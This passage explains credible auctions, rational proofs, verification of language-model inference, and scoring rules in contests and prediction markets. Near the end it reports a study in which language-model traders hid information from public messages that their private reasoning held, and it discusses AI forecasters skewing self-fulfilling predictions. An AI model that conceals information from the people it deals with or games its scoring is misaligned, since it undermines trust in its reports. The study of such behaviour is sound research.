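1. **Commit.** Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards it to the other bidders.
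2. **Deposit.** Each bidder puts down enough money to cover a fine.
3. **Reveal.** Once all the commitments are in, bidders open them. The auctioneer forwards the openings so that everyone can check them.
4. **Forfeit.** Unopened bids count as zero. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. Anyone who did not open their bid loses the deposit to the winner, and the others get theirs back.

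The auctioneer can still pose as extra bidders. Suppose there is one real bidder, who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, the minimum price is 1, and ties go to the real bidder. An honest auctioneer earns 1. Without a deposit, a dishonest auctioneer could commit to a fake bid of 2, wait for the real bid, and open the fake one only if the real bid was 2. The dishonest auctioneer would earn 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.5.

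A deposit of 1 removes this gain. When the real bid is 1, opening the fake bid loses the sale, and leaving it closed brings in 1 but forfeits the deposit. The auctioneer earns nothing in both cases, so the average falls back to 1. The forfeited deposit has to go to the winner, because an auctioneer who collected it would be paying themselves. The auction can't instead wait until everyone has opened their bids, because connections fail and a saboteur could commit to a bid and disappear.

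An auctioneer who opens every fake bid has only raised the minimum price, without knowing the real bids. If the real bids are 100 and 60, a fake bid of 90 makes the winner pay 90 instead of 60. If they are 80 and 60, the fake bid wins and the item goes unsold. When the minimum price was already set to maximise expected revenue, fake bids like this do not increase it.

Bidders have slightly weaker protection than in an ordinary second-price auction, because honesty is guaranteed to be best for each bidder only if the others open their commitments. Ferreira and Weinberg describe a rival who makes an enormous bid and refuses to open it only if they receive one particular commitment. A bidder facing that rival would do better to send that commitment than to bid honestly. Bidders also have to put down a deposit, which they lose if their connection fails when they need to open their commitments.

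### How large the deposit must be

If everyone knows that no bidder values the item above 1,000, a deposit of 1,001 is enough, because an auctioneer who leaves a fake bid unopened loses more than any winner could pay. When there is no such limit, or a deposit that large is impractical, whether a deposit deters fake bids depends on how quickly very high values become rare.

Ferreira and Weinberg measure this with Myerson's virtual value,

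φ(x) = x − (1 − F(x))/f(x),

where F(x) is the probability that a bidder's value is below x and f(x) is the density of values at x. The seller's best minimum price is the point where φ reaches zero. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, φ(x) = x − (100 − x) = 2x − 100, so the best minimum price is 50. A distribution is α-strongly regular if φ rises by at least α for each unit that x rises. The even spread satisfies this with α = 2.

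If α is at least 1, high values become rare at least as fast as under an exponential distribution. A deposit equal to the best minimum price is then enough for any number of bidders. In the even-spread example, that deposit is 50.

If α is between 0 and 1, the auction can be made almost credible. For any small ε, a large enough deposit ensures that an honest auctioneer earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of what the best undetectable cheating would earn. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that the remaining gap cannot always be closed when there are several bidders.

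At α = 0, the auction can fail completely. Suppose there is only one real bidder, whose value exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1. Any minimum price p then earns p × 1/p = 1 on average. The auctioneer commits to n fake bids. The lowest is n² times the deposit, and each of the others is n² times the one below it. After seeing the real bid, the auctioneer opens only the fake bids below it, or all of them if the real bid is below every fake one. Each fake bid adds almost 1 to expected revenue, as if the seller could set all n minimum prices at once. Forfeited deposits cost the auctioneer at most 1/n on average because forfeits are rare. Ten fake bids raise the auctioneer's expected revenue from 1 to at least 9.8, and a larger deposit doesn't help because the auctioneer can raise the fake bids in proportion.

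### Letting everyone see the messages

The gap for α between 0 and 1 comes from the auctioneer's control over messages. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) gives an example with two bidders. At 10 p.m. the auctioneer tells the first bidder that bidding has closed, and soon learns their bid. The second bidder still thinks bidding is open. At 10:20 the auctioneer sends them an invented rival's commitment to a bid based on the first bidder's, and the auction looks normal to both bidders.

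Chitra and colleagues have bidders post their commitments and openings on a public channel, such as a blockchain, where everyone sees each message at the same time and the auctioneer cannot delay or delete any. The auctioneer must therefore commit to every fake bid before anyone opens a real one. This makes the auction fully credible for every α above 0, though it can still fail at α = 0.

The deposits in their proof can be very large. For n bidders and α below 1, the deposit is the best minimum price multiplied by

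(n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α).

With ten bidders, the deposit is 80 times the minimum price at α = 0.5 and about 200,000 times at α = 0.25. Smaller deposits might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A seller also has to know roughly how bidders' values are distributed, and the rarest, highest values are the hardest to estimate.

### What fails when the envelope fails

If commitments no longer hide the bids, the auctioneer can read the bids of 100 and 60 before bidding closes, commit to a fake bid of 99 and open it later. This is the cheat from the start of this section, and it makes the winner pay 99 instead of 60. The deposit doesn't prevent it, because the auctioneer opens every bid. Rival bidders gain little from reading the bids, because knowing them doesn't help a bidder acting alone in a second-price auction.

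If commitments stop binding, the auctioneer can cheat without reading any bids early. They commit to an arbitrary fake bid, wait until the real bidders have revealed 100 and 60, and open the fake one as 99, again forfeiting nothing. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example with values of 1 and 2, the auctioneer commits to 2 and opens the commitment as 1 whenever the real bid is 1, which brings the average back up to 1.5. Ferreira and Weinberg call the auction "computationally credible" because an auctioneer with unlimited computing power could always cheat this way.

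An auctioneer can also cheat without opening or altering anyone's commitment. In the basic Pedersen scheme, multiplying a commitment by 2 raises the hidden bid by 1, and dividing by 2 lowers it by 1. An auctioneer could use a sealed bid of 100 to make a sealed bid of 99 without knowing either number, then open the new bid once the real bidder had revealed theirs. Cryptographers call such a scheme malleable. Ferreira and Weinberg prevent this by combining the scheme with digital signatures, which must also be secure.

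### The assumption in December 2026

AI systems have started to find weaknesses in cryptography that human reviewers missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two July results by the model Claude Mythos Preview, including an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years as a candidate for a US standard. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers claimed.

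The other result sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack would still require 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of messages the attacker chooses, which is far beyond any computer.

Neither result breaks a commitment scheme or affects a system in use. The attack on HAWK is more relevant to auctions, because signatures would stop an auctioneer from altering sealed bids. It is also more worrying because, as Cryptography Engineering notes, it used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Other public-key schemes may have similar weaknesses, because they need one-way functions with a tidy mathematical structure, and few people have studied the handful available. Ciphers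 like AES are deliberately messy, which makes them harder to break.

Commitments can be built from hash functions, which scramble data. A bidder publishes the hash of the bid combined with a long random string, and later reveals the bid and the string. Anthropic reports that Mythos improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. However, the simple version of this scheme lacks the perfect hiding of the Pedersen scheme.

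The December 5 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI is more serious because it concerns cryptography already in use. It names no algorithm, but NIST's post-quantum standards avoid the weaknesses because they rest on different mathematics, which suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key methods they replace. Pedersen commitments depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies some of those older methods, but the statement does not confirm that it is affected. Both companies now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Auction houses that rely on Pedersen commitments have good reason to bring forward their own replacements, as do users of the computational proofs in the next section, many of which rest on similar assumptions.

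### What a replacement can repair

An auctioneer can protect future auctions by switching to a sound commitment scheme before the next one opens. The NIST post-quantum standards cover encryption and signatures but not commitments, so the auctioneer would have to choose a scheme separately. The auctioneer would also have to stop using the old set-up. In the Pedersen scheme, participants can use the same public numbers in any number of auctions, so a cheat who spends months finding the secret exponent can then break binding in every later auction that uses those numbers, however short the auction is.

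Replacing a broken commitment scheme cannot make bids already published under it secret again. This matters little in the deferred revelation auction, because bidders open their bids anyway and only the unopened ones can still be exposed. It matters more in auctions that keep losing bids sealed. If those bids are on a blockchain under a scheme that no longer hides them, anyone can read them, and a seller could use them to set a higher minimum price for the same bidder next time. Pedersen commitments avoid this problem, because even solving the discrete logarithm problem would not reveal an unopened bid.

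A new scheme also cannot show whether someone cheated under the old one, because a false opening of a Pedersen commitment passes the same check as a true one. The weaknesses announced in December have always existed, so if they affect binding, an auctioneer who discovered them earlier could have overcharged winners without leaving a trace in the commitments.

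## Paying a stronger computer for a correct answer

A company that buys a long calculation from a cloud provider usually can't check the result, because it would have to repeat the calculation. The provider might return a guess or run a cheaper calculation than the one the customer paid for. Cryptography can prevent this only if the provider can't break it, and a provider chosen for its powerful computers might be able to. Azar and Micali (2012) showed in *Rational Proofs* that a suitable payment can keep even a provider with unlimited computing power honest, as long as the provider cares only about money.

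### Paying for a count

Their main example is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, where an assignment sets each variable to true or false. This is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero. A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 assignments. The protocol has three steps:

1. The provider states how many assignments satisfy the formula. Dividing by 1,048,576 gives the claimed share, q.
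2. The client sets every variable by tossing a coin and tests the formula once. Let X be 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not.
3. The client pays the prize multiplied by 1 − (X − q)².

The squared term is the Brier penalty from the opening section. The test succeeds with a probability equal to the true share, so the provider is like a forecaster who knows the exact chance of rain. Any error in q lowers its expected payment by the prize times the square of that error. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and a quarter of the assignments satisfy the formula. An honest provider gets $437.50 if the test succeeds and $937.50 if it fails, for an expected payment of $812.50. A provider that claims half gets $750 whether the test succeeds or fails.

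The client never finds out whether the count is right. It tests one assignment, which takes time proportional to the length of the formula, and the provider sends only its answer. A conventional interactive proof of the same count, the sumcheck protocol, takes 20 rounds of questions and answers, one for each variable, but catches a false count almost every time. Azar and Micali proved that with a fixed number of rounds, rational proofs can handle problems that conventional proofs probably can't. This advantage disappears if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem.

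Extra computing power doesn't help the provider find a better lie, because reporting the true count already earns the highest expected payment, but it might help the provider predict the test. Computers usually generate random numbers with a program, and a provider that could work out the program's next output would know the test's result in advance. It could then claim 0% or 100% and collect the full $1,000. To guard against a provider with unlimited computing power, the client therefore needs physical randomness, such as coin tosses.

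### Why the incentive is too small

A count that is wrong by one changes q by 1/2²⁰ and costs the provider the square of that, about 9 × 10⁻¹³ of the prize. On a prize of $1 million, this is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. If an exact count costs the provider one cent more to compute than a near miss, the prize must be about $11 billion to make the exact count worthwhile, and each further variable quadruples the required prize. The loss would also do little to deter a provider with any outside reason to prefer a slightly different count.

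Near misses also take little computation to produce. A provider could test 10,000 random assignments and report the share that satisfied the formula. In the $1,000 example, it would expect to lose about 2 cents and would save 99% of the work. This problem doesn't appear in a model that assumes unlimited computing power, because a provider that computes without effort has no reason to give up even a tiny gain.

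In *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, which presents results first published with Micali in 2013, Azar (2014) looks for problems where the loss from a wrong answer can exceed the cost of computing the right one. Counting satisfying assignments doesn't qualify because, under standard assumptions, it needs a prize that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A smaller prize is enough for counting the 1s in a list of n bits. The client looks at one random bit, and a count that is wrong by one loses 1/n² of the prize. For 1,000 bits that is a millionth, so a prize of just over $10,000 outweighs a computing cost of one cent. But if a calculation has d layers of such counts, each using the results of the one below, the prize grows roughly as n²ᵈ. With three layers, the loss falls from a millionth of the prize to 10⁻¹⁸ of it.

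Azar makes the provider lose more for a false answer by having it write out its whole calculation. Any program can be broken into simple logical operations that each compute one bit from one or two earlier ones. The provider must record the result of every operation before it learns which one the client will check. The client then picks one at random, reads only the few bits that make up its inputs and output, and pays the full prize if the output is correct for those inputs and nothing otherwise. A false final answer requires at least one incorrect operation, so with a million operations it lowers the provider's expected payment by at least a millionth of the prize.

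For some kinds of problem, *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) gives protocols in which checking is very fast and the stronger computer loses a fixed share of its payment for a wrong answer, however large the problem.

### Selling many wrong answers

Raising the prize doesn't help against a provider that can sell many answers. In *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, Campanelli and Gennaro (2015) pointed out that a fast wrong answer can be more profitable than a slow right one, because the provider can move on to the next job. In the counting example, claiming half always earns $750 and an honest count earns at most $1,000, so two guesses pay more than one honest count. A provider could make thousands of guesses in the time an honest count takes. The client could make guessing half earn nothing by deducting $750 from every payment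 and charging the provider when the result is negative. But a provider that tested 10,000 random assignments would still earn nearly as much as an honest one.

*Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) traces the problem to scoring rules, which reduce the payment only slowly as an answer gets worse. Its protocol pays all or nothing. It suits calculations that need little memory, because the provider has to send snapshots of the machine's entire memory. The provider first sends the final snapshot and the one from halfway through. The client picks one half of the calculation at random, asks for the snapshot from the middle of that half, and repeats this until a single step remains. The client checks that step itself and pays only if it is correct.

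If the final snapshot is false, at least one half must contain an error, whatever the provider claims about the middle. A calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and the client has roughly a one in a million chance of following the error down to a single step. The chance is this small only because the cheating provider has done most of the calculation. A provider that skipped it would have to invent snapshots, which would rarely follow from one another, so the client would be more likely to find an error.

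A cheating provider can still save some effort by waiting to see which half the client picks. It first computes the true halfway snapshot, which takes half the work. If the client picks the first half, that half is already correct and the provider can stop. If the client picks the second half, the provider repeats the trick on that half. On average it does two-thirds of the honest work and almost always gets paid. The client can prevent this by demanding immediate replies, which force the provider to compute in advance. A guarantee across many jobs also needs an assumption about guessing, for example that a provider that does half the work has only about a 50% chance of knowing the answer. Campanelli and Gennaro also mention the option of assuming that the provider's computing power is bounded.

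### Faster checking against a bounded provider

Rational arguments use payments and also assume that the provider can't break certain cryptography. In 2014, Guo, Hubacek and colleagues showed that a client can use one to check a calculation that splits into many short parallel parts. The check needs a single exchange of messages and takes the client less time than reading the input. Their 2015 paper, *Rational Sumchecks*, extended the method to every calculation that takes polynomial time.

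Conventional proofs can't be checked that fast. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro show why in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*. Suppose a client wants to know whether a million-bit file contains an odd number of ones. Changing one bit changes the right answer, but a client that reads only 1,000 bits will almost certainly miss the change. A provider could therefore reuse a convincing proof for the original file to support the wrong answer for the altered one. A rational argument can tolerate this because it only has to make the wrong answer pay less on average than the right one.

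The assumption about the provider's power makes the single exchange possible. In the protocol with snapshots, the client must hide each choice until the provider has answered the previous question, because a provider that knew all the choices in advance could put its error where the client would never check. The 2015 scheme instead sends all the questions at once, encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider compute its answers without reading the questions. A provider that broke the encryption could arrange its errors around the questions, and a wrong answer could then earn as much as a right one.

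Such encryption is too slow for the 2015 scheme to be practical. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro built the first rational argument for general calculations that runs on ordinary hardware, but it needs more messages, and their number grows with the logarithm of the input's size. The benefit is greatest when the input is large. In Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs, processing a public input of about a million items can take 1,000 times as long as the core of the check. In the new scheme, the client looks at only a few positions in the input and relies on the payment to keep the provider honest about the rest. Rational arguments would fail if P = NP, because the cryptography they use would break, though Campanelli and colleagues note that some rational proofs would still work.

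### Proofs that are hard to fake

Cryptographic arguments are designed for cases where a provider wants to deceive the client more than it wants to be paid. False proofs exist, but finding one should take more computing than any provider can do. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau developed the idea in the 1980s, and Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to make such arguments short.

In Kilian's method, the provider writes a long proof in a special format that spreads any error widely, so that a client can detect it by reading a few random positions. The provider keeps this proof and hashes its pieces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single 256-bit number remains. It sends the client this number, and the client asks to see some random pieces. For a proof with a million pieces, the provider sends about 20 hashes with each requested piece, which the client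 uses to check the piece against the number it already has.

There are far more possible proofs than 256-bit hashes, so many proofs must lead to the same hash. A provider that could find suitable proofs with the same hash could answer each question with a piece from whichever one looked right. But with a sound hash function, finding any two inputs with the same hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Micali then removed the need for the client to ask questions. The provider derives them by hashing its own commitment, so it can publish a single proof that anyone can check. But this also lets a dishonest provider test false proofs in private. If the questions expose a false proof, the provider can change a detail to get new questions and try again. A one in a trillion chance of passing is safe enough when the client asks the questions and sees every failure, but a provider working alone could make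 a trillion attempts and would probably succeed. Designers have to make the chance much smaller, and smaller still as computers get faster.

A breakthrough in cryptanalysis would do more damage than faster computers. When a rational proof's incentive is too weak, the client may get a careless answer, but a provider that breaks the cryptography behind an argument can produce a proof of any false statement that passes the client's checks. Old proofs can no longer be trusted either, unless the client can show that they date from before the break.

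For some calculations, *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes interactive proofs that no provider can fake, whatever its computing power. An honest provider needs only polynomial time, and the client needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The method is efficient for calculations with a modest number of layers, such as neural networks. Many systems for checking language models combine it with cryptographic commitments to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These commitments let the provider keep the weights secret, but the proof is then secure only if the provider's computing power is again assumed to be limited.

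### Checking the work of language models

A customer of an AI service can't easily tell whether an answer came from the model they paid for or from a smaller, cheaper one. The provider can use a cryptographic argument to show that it ran a model with specific weights. *DiFR* (2025) called this approach impractical. One system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving each of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) separately would take 18 days.

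Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures reported by their developers. One of these systems, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proves how well a trained model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the work required does not depend on how long the training took.

| System | What it proves | Cost of the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
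| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | A whole answer from GPT-2, 124 million weights | 174 tokens a minute | CPU server |
| Attestable | Answers from Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations of a 512-token audit, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | One A100 GPU |

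At Attestable's rate, proving a 2,000-token answer takes 38 seconds. The model is more than twice the size of the one in the 18-day estimate. The systems differ in hardware and numerical precision, so the table can't be used to rank their methods. Proving is still much slower than running the model. DeepProve's developers report a slowdown of 24 to about 1,000 times. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights, proving a fine-tuning step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

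Checking is usually much faster than proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a result from a model with 7 billion weights, while the client took 2.4 seconds to check it. In the paper's own method, the provider commits to all the values inside the network in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through it. The client checks these in 12 milliseconds, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Like Azar's check of one random operation, this covers only part of the calculation, so a single check may miss an error elsewhere. *NanoZK* (2026) covers every layer, with a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each, so many machines can work in parallel.

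A valid proof may show less than the customer expects. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the provider chooses weights that make most of a large model redundant. The provider can then run a much smaller calculation and still produce a valid proof for the large model. They also found that the version of zkLLM's code they tested accepted proofs even after they had altered the model's weights. Even a perfect proof shows only that the model produced the answer, which may still be wrong.

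Most open-source proof systems that can handle large language models rely on elliptic curves, a branch of public-key cryptography that a large quantum computer would break. The weaknesses announced in December may also affect elliptic curves. A provider that could break this cryptography could charge for a large model, run a small one and attach a valid proof. Commitments based on hash functions are a plausible alternative, but Xia and colleagues found no system that uses them to prove a large language model's work from start to finish. In their test on one block of such a model, switching to hashes made the proof seven times larger but cut proving time by a third and checking time by about 60%. Part of the difference came from the hash-based version working with smaller numbers.

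Providers could avoid most of the cost by committing to every calculation and proving only a random sample, which Xia and colleagues list as an open problem. Honesty would then depend on payments again. If the customer demands proof for 1% of answers and the provider saves one cent each time it uses a cheaper model, the fine for a failed proof has to be more than $1. The provider must commit to each answer before the customer picks the sample, because otherwise it could run the expensive model only for the answers it has to prove.

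## Scoring rules in contests, markets and self-fulfilling forecasts

The Brier penalty makes honesty the best strategy, however much forecasters can compute, only if they care solely about their expected score and cannot influence the event. These conditions often fail because forecasters compete for a prize that goes only to the best score, trade more than once in the same market, or publish predictions that people act on. A proper scoring rule can then reward a false report, and forecasters who calculate well can find it.

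### Contests for the best score

Two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The lie raises the forecaster's expected penalty by 0.0001, but the prize depends only on whose penalty is lower.

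The rival can answer with 62%, and the two keep raising their reports until both tell the organiser 100%, though both believe the probability is 60%. Neither then wants to lower their report, because a lower report would win only if the event didn't happen, which they think has a 40% chance.

The best lie is harder to compute when there are many events and rivals. Twenty yes-or-no events have about a million possible combinations of results. A contestant would have to work out, for every set of reports they consider, which combinations make them win and how likely each is. They would also need a good guess at what everyone else will submit.

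By 2017, contestants could use simulation to work out a strategic entry, so the difficulty of the calculation was already poor protection against dishonest forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

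A contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly best. In a contest with one event, if the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster might make has one of four results: it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must share a result, and a forecaster whose true belief is one of these reports loses nothing by giving another with the same result.

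Witkowski and colleagues therefore award the prize by lottery. With n forecasters, and a score equal to 1 minus the Brier penalty, each forecaster's chance of winning a one-event contest is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. Forecasters control only their own score, so they maximise their chance of winning by reporting what they believe, even if they have read every rival's entry. In the example, reporting 61% against 60% now lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%.

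However, the lottery often fails to pick the best forecaster. The formula never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. With many events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows, but slowly. If two forecasters have average penalties of 0.20 and 0.24, the better one wins 52% of the lotteries and needs about 1,700 events to have a 95% chance of the prize. This version is truthful only if forecasters believe that the events are independent.

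### Forecasts that change the event

A newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters who know how their reports affect the outcome. The paper counts a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is public.

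Suppose that reporting q makes the event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The only fixed point is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier penalty for reporting q works out as

0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

The expected penalty reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5, so the honest report is the worst one available. The best reports are 0 and 1, which both have an expected penalty of 0.1. A forecaster who reports 0 is wrong by ten percentage points, because the event then has a probability of 0.1. But compared with the honest forecast, reporting 0 lowers the event's probability by 40 points and reporting 1 raises it by 40, and the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one to the other.

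Weaker influence also distorts reports. Suppose the event's probability is 0.64 + 0.2q, where q is the forecaster's report. The honest report is 80%, because the event then has a probability of 80%. Raising the report to 81% makes the event slightly more likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.0012. The report is now 0.8 percentage points too high, but this adds only the square of the error, about 0.00006, to the penalty. The expected penalty is lowest at a report of 90%, although the event then has a probability of only 82%.

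Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any smooth scoring rule of this kind, the best report short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point if the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the report can be wrong by up to half the strength of the influence, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of up to ten percentage points. In simulations with five outcomes, they found errors of similar size.

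A different scoring rule can reduce the error for yes-or-no events to any desired level, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But every rule with this guarantee requires stakes that vary enormously. The forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy about probabilities near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy about probabilities near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no rule can provide the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence.

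Oesterheld and colleagues propose changing what the forecaster optimises. An AI system in training can treat the event's probability as given, choose the best report for it, observe the resulting probability, and repeat. In the first example, a system that starts by reporting 20% finds that the probability is now 26%, reports 26%, finds 30.8%, and gradually approaches the honest report of 50%. Some kinds of trial-and-error learning also lead to fixed points, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

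These methods make reports accurate, but they don't ensure a good outcome. In the paper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Repeatedly adjusting the forecast leads to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's proposal for AI forecasters removes the forecast's influence by asking for predictions about a world in which the forecast has no effect.

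Forecasters who cannot estimate their influence don't know which distortion would be profitable. They mostly lack information about how readers respond, which a system that issues thousands of forecasts and sees the results could learn.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned scoring rules into a market. The market displays a probability, and anyone may change it. Whoever does so receives the score for the new figure and pays the score for the old one. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from r to q receives

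- b × log(q/r) if the event happens
- b × log((1 − q)/(1 − r)) if it does not

where b sets the stakes. With b = $100 and natural logarithms, someone who raises the probability from 50% to 70% wins $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't. If the trader is right about the 70%, the expected profit is $8.23.

Each trader receives the score for their own report and pays the score for the previous one, so the scores for all reports between the first and last cancel out. The sponsor of a yes-or-no market therefore loses at most b × log 2, or $69.31 here, however many people trade. A trader who acts once can't change the previous report, and a proper scoring rule determines what they receive for their own, so they do best by moving the probability to what they believe.

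Traders who plan to trade again later can also bluff, which *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) defines as betting against one's own information to mislead others and profit from their mistakes later. For example, two teams are building a project that has a 90% chance of finishing on time if both chose the same supplier, X or Y, and a 10% chance otherwise. Ann knows her team chose X, and Ben knows his own team's choice. To an outsider, Ann's team was equally likely to choose either supplier, and Ben's had a 60% chance of choosing X. Ann trades first, then Ben, then Ann again.

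| | Ann is honest | Ann bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's first trade | 50% to 58%, expected gain $1.29 | 50% to 42%, expected loss $3.88 |
| What Ben concludes | Ann's team chose X | Ann's team chose Y |
| Ben's trade | To the correct figure, 90% or 10% | To the wrong one of the two |
| Ann's second trade | Nothing left to correct | Corrects it, expected gain $175.78 |

Most of Ann's profit comes from Ben, whose expected loss is about $135. He would stop trusting her first trade if he knew she might do this, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

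The bluff is profitable because the two suppliers' names are worth little separately but a lot together. Chen and colleagues prove that honest betting is never an equilibrium in a finite market under this rule if traders' private information is independent. Their example is votes in an election, where voters decide separately and their votes then determine the result.

Bluffing is unprofitable, and honest betting is the only equilibrium, when traders' information is independent once the outcome is known. Suppose the traders are consumers who have each tested one product from a batch that is either well or badly made. Their results overlap because each is partial evidence about the same fact, so a trader who waits or misleads others gives up profit that someone else can take.

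A sponsor can discourage bluffs by reducing the payments for later trades. Chen and colleagues show that the price then approaches the fully informed price exponentially fast, even when traders might bluff. But discouraging Ann completely would require cutting her second payment to less than 3% of its original value, and traders who learn something new late would then have little reason to share it.

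### Language models as traders

Ann's calculation takes a few lines, but she has to predict how Ben will interpret her trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Teams of three models traded under the logarithmic rule, with private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. They could also post public messages and leave themselves private notes. Eight models took part in 1,772 markets.

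Galanis told some models to maximise their payoff over all their remaining rounds and others to consider only the current one. The instruction made no significant difference to the accuracy of prices, as theory predicts for the questions in this experiment. The messages give more direct evidence of strategy. In 99% of markets, the models' public messages were on average much shorter than their private reasoning and left out information it contained. But the models became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds. They behaved as if the market were about to close, then became secretive again. They were no more open on their own final turn, when honesty could not have reduced their payoff.

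The models therefore hid information but did not carry out the kind of plan over several rounds that Ann's bluff requires. In April 2026 Galanis tested three stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They produced accurate prices more often in the three easier types of market but not in the hardest, which requires several steps of reasoning about what others know. Developers have released even stronger models since then, so a failure to plan is weak evidence that a trader won't bluff.

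### Bots on Polymarket

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, matches buyers with sellers instead of using a scoring rule. A YES share pays $1 if an event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who buys YES at 55 cents and NO at 40 cents is guaranteed a profit of 5 cents. This arbitrage requires no opinion about the event.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction. The number of bids from the biggest accounts suggested that they were run by bots.

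Nearly all of the profit came from arbitrage that takes only simple arithmetic to find. About $10.6 million came from pairs of YES and NO shares, and about $29 million from sets of shares in one question with several possible answers. Arbitrage between related questions takes much more computation to find, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. After automatic and manual checks, only 13 pairs allowed this kind of arbitrage, and traders had made about $95,000 from them. Better software might find links that this search missed.

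Using a stricter count, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found a much lower total of $291,424 for the same period. They counted only profits they could trace to a complete set of shares or to Polymarket's conversion tool, and left out simple YES-and-NO pairs. The tool converts one bundle into another with the same payoff. In a three-way race, NO on A plus NO on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus YES on C. If the first bundle is cheaper, a trader can buy it, convert it immediately and sell the YES share.

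The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues see this as a sign of growing competition, although changes in the mix of markets may also have contributed. Price errors are rarer where traders can correct them quickly. In a sample from April and May 2026, they found 36 profitable mispricings in the direction the tool can convert and 2,098 in the direction it can't.

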